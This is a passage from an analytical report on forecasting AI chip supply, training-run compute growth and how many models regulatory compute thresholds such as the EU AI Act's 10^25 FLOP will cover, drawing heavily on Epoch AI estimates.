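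For 2027, 2.4 × 25 million gives 60 million H100-equivalents of new chips. Adding the 40 million that already exist gives 100 million. The efficiency figure is 2.4 rather than the 2.2 that the trend implies because Dean expected AI companies to use their own AI systems to help design specialised chips.

Dean estimated that AI chips took at most 3% of the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers TSMC made in 2023, when some of those lines were reportedly running at only 70% of capacity. If AI's use of wafers doubled every year, it would reach 48% of 2023 capacity by 2027 (Dean says about 40%). TSMC was also adding about 15% more capacity a year, which would lower the share to about 27%. AI chipmakers could therefore keep growing for several years by taking wafers from other customers. After taking most of the available wafers, they could grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories. Dean expected this to slow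 the growth of chip output to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. With the same gains in efficiency, computing power would then grow about 1.7 times a year.

The least certain numbers in the forecast are the raw growth rate of 2 and the division by 1.2, because both are Dean's judgement. Without that division, growth would rise to 2.7 times a year and the stock at the end of 2027 to about 154 million. Together, though, the two numbers give a rate very close to the manufacturers' own figure of 1.6, so the forecast is more cautious than it first looks.

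A more serious weakness is that the model assumes a fixed amount of memory per unit area of silicon. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300 has 144 for each of its two dies, so the same supply of memory now equips fewer processors. The 1.2 was meant to cover only manufacturing difficulty.

The forecast also calculates that the chips would require $1 trillion of data-centre spending and 62 gigawatts of power in 2027, but neither limits output in the model. Dean's method would still project 100 million H100-equivalents if buyers ran short of money or power.

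### Counting the chips already sold

A forecaster needs a starting point, and chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database explains how it estimates Nvidia's sales from the company's accounts:

chips sold = revenue from a chip ÷ its average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models based on what Nvidia's executives say about each product. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a Blackwell GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, so $11 billion implies 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so together they add 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents to the world's supply.

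This method can be checked against Jensen Huang's public statement that by October 2025 Nvidia had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, possibly because the model assigns too much revenue to the older chips or sets Blackwell's price too high. The Hopper estimate is too high, which partly offsets this error. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is 10.7 million, 7% below Huang's 11.5 million.

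The method is less reliable for other companies. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom for them and divides that by a price per chip, which it estimates from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon's Trainium chips, it relies on one company disclosure, the size of known data centres and a few analysts' estimates. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates of the number of chips.

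Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals for most of its estimates, and they typically span a factor of two, or about 1.5 times in either direction. Its figures for Nvidia are the most certain and those for Amazon the least. The database compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, while Dean uses TPP, but the two measures usually give similar results.

Counting data centres gives a separate check on these figures. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. This count can confirm that a large part of the estimated supply exists, but not the total, because the 44% is itself calculated from an estimate of the total.

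### Chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with about 20 million H100-equivalents of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean had forecast 18 million. Not all of this computing power was running, because chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year, or about 12 million if it takes six.

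The gap is this large because sales grow so fast that much of the stock is always new. If the stock grows by a factor g each year and installation takes L years, then

running stock = sold stock × g^(−L)

The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so a three-month delay gives 20 × 3^(−0.25) = 15 million, and a six-month delay gives 20 × 3^(−0.5) = 11.5 million, both close to Epoch AI's figures. A forecast that treats every sold chip as available would have overstated the computing power that developers could use at the end of 2025 by 25% to 67%.

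Manufacturers also hold unsold chips. In January 2026 Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost. Reuters reported that at the end of 2025 its inventory included about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia probably meant to sell in China. These chips used wafers, packaging and memory but don't appear in sales figures, so estimated production can be well above estimated sales in the same quarter.

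The database doesn't subtract retired chips. This has mattered little so far, because most of the stock is less than two years old. It would matter more if sales stopped growing, since old chips would then make up a larger share of the total.

The same sources allow a rough estimate for 2026. Companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports growth of 2.6 times over the following year. That gives about 31 million by mid-2026.

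### How fast supply is growing

In 2026, Epoch AI published two estimates of how fast computing capacity is growing. Its January estimate was 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1), a doubling time of seven months. Epoch AI described this as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold in each quarter, so the figure measures growth in quarterly sales.

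In October, Epoch AI estimated that chip sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the rate given earlier. Sales are also a flow, as Epoch AI says.

Most of the difference comes from 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Only the January estimate includes that surge. The January data also start at different times for different companies: early 2022 for Nvidia, late 2022 for Google, and 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Adding those last three raises the quarterly total by about a third at once, which appears as growth in the trend line. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, but the table, which adds up its January figures for the third quarter of each year, suggests that the effect can change a single year's result considerably.

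| Third quarter | All companies covered, in millions of H100-equivalents | Growth | Nvidia and Google only | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.39 | | 0.39 | |
| 2024 | 1.36 | 3.5× | 1.02 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 3.89 | 2.9× | 3.17 | 3.1× |

Growth appears to slow between 2024 and 2025 when all companies are included, but it speeds up when only Nvidia and Google are counted. The October estimate is a better starting point for a forecast because it avoids this problem by starting when the data cover all the main companies. The choice matters because quarterly sales would multiply by 11 in two years if they grew 3.3 times a year, but by 6 if they grew 2.5 times a year.

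Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence Epoch AI found for this wasn't statistically significant. Nvidia was also between chip generations and had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Chip sales tend to jump when a new generation arrives, so a slow quarter just before one is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

The stock follows the flow with a delay. In any year,

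growth of the stock = 1 + (capacity sold that year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, it began the year at 6.7 million and companies bought 13.3 million. If sales then grow 2.5 times in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock would grow 2.7 times, to 53 million. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would eventually grow 2.5 times a year too. A forecaster who applies the growth rate of sales directly to the stock therefore makes only a small error when sales growth is steady, but a large one when it changes suddenly.

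### Memory, packaging and wafers in late 2026

Epoch AI expects memory to remain the main limit through 2027. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines to equip them. The four US designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of their component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

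HBM makers can't expand production as easily as makers of ordinary memory, because stacking the chips is a difficult form of packaging. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* argues that the next generations of HBM will need thinner chips and finer connections between them, so packaging methods will limit memory output too.

TSMC's own packaging capacity is still growing, but more slowly. Analysts estimate CoWoS capacity at about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026, which is a 1.9-fold increase in 2025 and a 1.4-fold increase in 2026. Slower growth doesn't mean that packaging will become the main limit again, since TSMC gains little by building lines that would stand idle for lack of memory. But if memory makers expanded faster than planned, packaging could soon limit output again.

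Processor wafers are also becoming scarcer. Nvidia is moving to the 3 nm process with Rubin, and Google and AMD already use it for some of their chips, so AI companies will compete for a smaller supply of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that supply from TSMC's accounts. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8 billion from 3 nm wafers at about $20,000 each, which implies 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis put the number at 385,000.

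The chip researcher Dylan Patel has estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre full of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of these wafers, according to Longport, an investor news service. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world made about 1.4 million in 2025, enough to fill about 26 gigawatts of data centres if all of them had gone into Rubin chips. This figure is rough and relies on a second-hand report, but it shows why forecasters expect wafers to become a serious limit within a few years.

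Making more wafers requires more of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Patel puts the company's output at about 70 machines a year and doubts it can exceed 100 by the end of the decade. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's, treats these machines as the main long-term limit. It assumes that growth in AI computing slows from 3.4 times a year in the past to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. World capacity, measured by the power it needs, would then rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031.

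To check this result, Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. The forecast is below that limit, but it requires AI's share of advanced wafers to rise from about an eighth to nearly half. Phone and PC makers would have to give up many of their wafers, or buy fewer than they otherwise would.

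### Power and money

Factories can keep making AI chips even when buyers lack the power to run them. Epoch AI estimates how much power the chips need by multiplying the number of each model sold by its rated power, then multiplying the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full load, close to the peak demand of New York State. The 2.5 multiplier comes from one type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI's sales database uses a rougher factor of two, which would give 24 gigawatts.

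National generating capacity looks large enough for several more years of growth. Dean forecasts that AI will use 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, which is under 4% of the country's projected capacity. Delivering enough power to one place is harder. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI finds that developers have built the largest sites in under two years, while Europe 2031 forecasts that large projects will take several years even in optimistic cases. Either way, developers have to secure land and a grid connection long before TSMC makes the chips for the site.

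If power became the main limit, the gap between chips sold and chips running would grow. No published count measures that gap directly. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, so running chips were scarce compared with demand. But a shortage of either chips or power would have raised prices. The evidence that memory limits production is much stronger, because analysts can compare how much HBM exists with how much chipmakers use.

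Buyers could also run short of money. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that by the third quarter of the year, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate. In August, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic's plans found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. But Anthropic's revenue was growing exceptionally fast, so its case is weak evidence about companies whose revenue is growing more slowly.

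## Projecting the largest training runs

A forecast of chip supply gives an upper limit on the size of the largest training run, but lawmakers who set compute thresholds need to know how large that run will be. Analysts usually start with the past growth of training compute, identify what caused it, and then ask how long each cause can last.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

By the hardware identity, the growth of training compute is the product of four growth rates:

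growth in training compute = growth in number of chips × growth in run length × growth in chip speed × growth in utilisation

Epoch AI estimated these rates from models that ranked among the ten largest of their time, starting in 2018. The shares in the last column come from the logarithms of the rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
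| Run length | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Utilisation seems to have risen by a factor of about 1.1 a year. But Epoch AI leaves it out because only 22 models had usable figures and the data are also consistent with no growth. If included, it would account for about 7% of total growth.

Multiplying the three rates in the table gives growth of 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI measured 4.2 directly. The two estimates differ because developers publish different details about different models. Among models with all three figures published, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year.

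Using more chips and using them for longer both mean buying more chip time. Together they account for almost three quarters of the growth, about the same as spending's share in the earlier price-based calculation.

The split depends somewhat on which models are sampled. Among the five largest models of each period, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. The overall trend also depends on how outliers are treated. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of growth of 4 to 5 times a year excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

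### The largest AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on machines instead of models. They looked for systems on a single campus that used AI chips and were at least 1% as fast as the fastest system of the time. They ran automated web searches, used a language model to extract system names and chip counts from the results, and verified each system by hand. This gave them just over 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

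The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The last column of the table extends the trends from there.

| | Growth per year | Colossus, March 2025 | Projected leader, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5× | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0× | 300 MW | 9 GW |

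The projected machine would have the computing power of about 20 million H100s, as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Its data centre would cost roughly another $90 billion.

An extrapolation this long is sensitive to small changes in the growth rate. Power doubled every 13 months, which gives 9 GW, but doubling every 12 months would give more than 11 GW. The choice of trend line affects the result more. In June 2019 the fastest system was Summit, a US government machine with a speed of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The record grew only about 2.0 times a year from Summit to Colossus, because Summit was far ahead of most other systems in the top ten. Continuing that rate would give 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2030, while the rate for company-owned systems, 2.7 times a year, would give nearly 4 × 10^22. The company rate is the most relevant to AI developers, since Summit's owners built it for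 science.

The data are also limited. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. They expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases.

So far the largest sites have grown faster than this projection implied. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, though errors in the data could put the rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. Meta's Prometheus site had about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, while the supercomputer trend pointed to 500,000 for June. Colossus 2, built by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was the largest site by November, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI had projected that it would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and does not expect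 a much larger site before the second half of 2027. Two sites with more than 3 million each should follow around the end of that year, if their builders keep to schedule.

A training run can be much smaller than the developer's largest machine would allow. Pilz and colleagues divided the compute of the largest runs by their length and an assumed utilisation of 40% to estimate the machine speed each run needed. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned system was consistently about ten times faster than the largest run required. Part of the machine's capacity went to other work, so a developer could make a run much larger without building anything new.

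Pilz and colleagues also compared growth in system speed with growth in training compute. Company-owned systems, each measured at its fastest number format, became 3.0 times faster each year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two rates gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth in training compute.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date. It can start training early, with today's chips and methods, or wait and start with better ones. Starting early gives the run more time, but waiting makes each day of training more productive. If L is the length of the run in years and r is the rate at which chips and methods improve, then

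useful training by the release date ∝ L × e^(−rL)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ r. Epoch AI assumes that each year better algorithms let developers do three times as much with the same compute, and that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by the same date if it started later.

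Epoch AI's 90% interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The range is wide mostly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The formula would give about 12 months if algorithms improved twofold a year, and less than six if they improved sixfold.

In a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020, the length of training runs grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. Pilz and colleagues point out that without a limit, the same trend would produce runs of about 16 months by 2030.

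Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as the speed of the machines used for training. If that speed keeps growing 3.0 times a year, growth in training compute falls from 4.2 to 3.0 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by building machines faster, connecting several sites, or using more of each machine's capacity. With some engineering work, they can also add new chips partway through a run, so the limit is less strict than the formula suggests.

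### What could limit a run in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about 4 times a year until 2030. It studied four possible constraints: power, chip production, training data and the time signals take to move through a computer. An analyst making this kind of projection estimates the largest run each constraint would allow and uses the lowest figure as the forecast. Epoch AI concluded that runs of up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, could be technically feasible. Power and chip production were the biggest obstacles, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

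**Power.** The projected 9 GW supercomputer, with a peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, would need about nine and a half months at 40% utilisation to complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. To finish within the 8.6-month limit, the developer would need about 10 GW, or perhaps half that if it could train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic. The 2024 study had projected 6 GW. In a later white paper with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. That range includes enough power for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, but at the lower end it would take impractically long in 16-bit arithmetic.

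Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint, since 9 GW is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no existing factory or data centre needs that much. A developer could spread a run over several sites, each with its own supply, and they cite reports that Google and OpenAI did this for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that linking campuses into one cluster is still uncommon, and that developers have demonstrated it only below the frontier. If linking campuses works at full scale, the power available at any single site will matter much less.

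**Chips.** The 2024 study estimated that AI chip production could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year. Pilz and colleagues applied those rates to recent output and projected that 7.4 to 144 million chips would be made in 2030. The two million chips in their projected system would take between 1% and 27% of that. The high figure is possible, but it would require one company to secure over a quarter of the world's production for a single system.

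**Data.** A common rule of thumb is that developers get the most from their compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need a model with 41 trillion parameters and about 820 trillion tokens, some 50 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2028. Developers would then have to reuse text, generate it with other models, or put more compute into training that doesn't depend on large amounts of text.

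**Latency.** During training, a model processes one batch of data and updates its parameters before it starts on the next batch. Each of these steps takes a minimum time, because signals have to pass through the model's layers and between chips. Adding chips cannot shorten it. The shortest possible run is therefore

number of steps × minimum time per step

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond some size they add little to what the model learns. *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) puts the absolute "latency wall" at 2 × 10^31 FLOP, a hundred times the run projected for 2030. Moving data around the cluster becomes a problem at a much smaller scale, about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, although much larger batches might overcome this problem. The lower figure matters more for forecasts to 2030, because utilisation could fall well before training runs reach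 the wall.

Epoch AI's later work adds two reasons to expect slower growth. The first is the time construction takes. Epoch AI argues that companies are likely to increase their investment about tenfold at a time, checking the results before they pay for the next increase. Each step was quick when they could rent existing chips, but now they have to build data centres and expand chip factories first. If a tenfold step takes 18 months, compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. If it takes 30 months, the factor falls to 2.5.

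The other reason is that laboratories have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of all running AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, the two companies can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For computing power to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

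If spending stopped growing, training compute could still rise as chips delivered more performance per dollar. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that after 2027 to 2029 training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than now. If it now grows 4.5 times a year, dividing the logarithm of that rate by three to four gives growth of about 1.5 to 1.65 times a year, close to the recent growth in chip performance per dollar. That seems a reasonable floor if AI companies maintain their spending but can't increase it.

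### Training, experiments and users

Even a perfect hardware forecast doesn't determine the size of the largest run, because the developer chooses how to use its chips. It can put them into a final training run, into the many smaller experiments that come before one, or into inference for its customers. For one laboratory,

training compute = total computing speed × share given to the run × utilisation × time

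Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the first term for five leading laboratories. The last column below gives the calculated amount of computing each laboratory could have done in 90 days at 40% utilisation if it had used every chip for one run.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Largest possible 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
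| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP |

The OpenAI estimate is among the better ones because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it rests mainly on a memo about Anthropic that OpenAI,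 a competitor, sent to investors. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is unclear how their parent companies divide chips between AI research, advertising and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly 4-fold a year. Its largest training run grew at the same rate only if the run's share of that computing power stayed constant. In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference, according to Epoch AI. Research and training together received more than half of its compute in 2024 and about half in 2025, when inference took the rest. Anthropic still spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025.

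Under the even split, the research half of OpenAI's computing power in the table could supply at most 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP for a 90-day run. If the final run took a quarter of that half, it would use 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 4. Nobody outside the company knows the right fraction. Assuming the whole half instead of a quarter raises the estimate by a factor of four, which is about a year of growth at recent rates.

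Spending figures have the same weakness. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and its spending has been growing 4 times a year. But its revenue has also grown very fast, and a company with many more customers may need most of its new chips to serve them. To know how much will be left for training, a forecaster would have to predict demand for AI services and the profit from serving it.

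### GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how far a lab's choices can depart from the trend. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its main training stage to continue that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*. Instead, it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier.

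Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, the main stage, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, it learns particular skills, such as reasoning through a problem. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to use post-training compute, which let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

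In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount as before on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between tests. But even a much smaller saving would have made post-training a better use of OpenAI's additional spending than pre-training.

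OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long. Post-training a larger model requires slower, more expensive experiments and suitable data, which takes time to create. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic's stronger coding models. So it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Although the final run was smaller, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Even an analyst with an accurate count of OpenAI's chips would have wrongly expected a larger run.

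GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute would have increased by a factor of 56 over that period. The trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which often didn't have the best results. A government that wants to cover the most capable models therefore can't assume that a forecast of the largest training run applies to them.

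Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training could not keep producing gains for little extra compute. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months. Tripling it after that would roughly double the compute for the whole run, so developers would have less reason to favor post-training over pre-training. The reasoning about compute seems sound, but a shortage of good training data or practice tasks could still hold back both pre-training and post-training. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders still lack the figures to check the prediction.

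### When a run of 10^28 FLOP might happen

A worked example shows how much the growth rate matters. A run of 10^28 FLOP would be 20 times as large as Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, and the time to reach it is

years = ln 20 ÷ ln g

where g is the yearly growth factor. The dates below count from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to 10^28 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth in training compute continues | 4.5× | 2.0 | Mid-2027 |
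| Runs stop getting longer, machines grow as before | 3.0× | 2.7 | Spring 2028 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3.3 | Autumn 2028 |
| Spending stays flat and only chips improve | 1.5× | 7.4 | Late 2032 |

The hardware for such a run already exists or soon will. At 40% utilisation, the run would occupy about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, roughly the projected size of Colossus 2, for 8.6 months. Finishing in 90 days would require 3.2 million.

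Cost is unlikely to prevent it either. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. Twenty times as much compute would cost $10 billion at the same prices. If chip performance per dollar grew 1.35 times a year, that compute would cost about $5.5 billion after two years, or about $4.5 billion at the more recent rate of 1.49 times a year. OpenAI alone plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The first three rows of the table therefore look much more plausible than the last, and which of the three is most likely depends mainly on whether a developer sees enough benefit in one very large run.

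The starting point is less certain than it looks. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown by 2.5 to 4.5 times a year since Grok 4's release, it would have reached between 1.7 and 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Several laboratories had enough chips for a run of that size. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish very little about the training compute of their closed models, whose parameters are private, and Epoch AI has only limited data on such models since early 2025. Grok 4's figure is therefore a lower bound on the largest run, and the growth trend for the past year and a half is mostly extrapolated.

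Analysts also disagree about what to count as training compute. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, analysts could include or exclude the compute used to train the large model when they calculate the smaller model's total.

The missing data change the forecast about as much as the choice of growth rate. If a laboratory has already completed an undisclosed run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a run of 10^28 FLOP is 1.1 years away if training compute grows 4.5 times a year, and 1.8 years away if it grows 2.5 times a year.

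## How many models a fixed compute threshold will cover

Regulators can use a forecast of the largest training run to predict when the first model will cross a threshold. To plan their staff and budgets, they also need to know how many other models will cross it, which depends on how developers divide their computing power among models of different sizes.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

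| Rule | Threshold | Status | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce, while the order was in force |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Issued in January 2025, never enforced | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed in September 2025 | State legislature |
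| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | State legislature |

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also apply it to models below the threshold.

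The AI Diffusion Framework, which would have capped other countries' chip purchases, used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models", which faced extra requirements. California became the first state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, while New York was still considering its own bill. California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers that have a model above the threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. New York later amended its law to follow California's closely.

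Lawmakers seem to have chosen these thresholds mainly by looking at the models that existed at the time. Erben and colleagues think the EU picked 10^25 FLOP to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones when it drafted the Act. In Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, lawmakers called the number an "initial threshold" and asked for later adjustments. Heim and Koessler explain that the executive order was instead meant to cover future models, since no known model was then above 10^26 FLOP. Neither the recital nor the order includes an estimate of how many models officials expected to cover.

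The first detailed public forecasts of how many models a fixed compute threshold would cover came out in April and May 2025, after the EU and the Biden administration had set their thresholds. California's lawmakers could have used both forecasts, but they chose the same threshold as Biden's executive order.

The European Commission explained a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, more fully. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat that much training compute as one sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission again worked from existing models rather than a forecast. It chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that means about 17 trillion tokens, roughly what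 Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Commission had first proposed an even lower number, but raised it after deciding that some of its example models were research projects that the law shouldn't cover.

### From total computing power to a number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with all the computing power used for AI and divide it up until they reach individual models. They fitted their method to 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. To count as notable, a model must be highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, the best at some task or historically important.

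They begin with the growth of total AI computing. The compute used to train models in the database grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implies slower growth of 3.4 times a year, because the stock of chips grows 2.25 times and the share of it in use for AI grows 1.5 times. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight:

0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

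The weights are their own judgement, and they add random variation around the result.

Next they estimate the share of this compute that goes into training released models. They assume 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The drop slows the growth of training compute to about 3.1 times in 2027. These shares also come from Dean, except the one for 2028, because Kumar and Manning thought his 20% was too low. In Epoch AI's GATE model, a simulation of AI and the economy, the training share falls from 90% in 2024 to 70% by 2028, perhaps because its figure includes experiments. But most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, which suggests that even 40% may be too high for released models alone.

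Kumar and Manning then need the size of the largest model. In 2020, GPT-3 used 46% of the training compute in the database, while in 2022 the largest model used only 15%. They draw the largest model's share at random between 5% and 50%. For 2025 to 2028 they favour the lower part of this range, with a middle value of about 16%, because they expect more developers to train models near the frontier.

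The last step divides the rest of the training compute among smaller models. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the data roughly followed a simple rule:

share of compute used by models of size m or smaller = (m ÷ largest model)^k

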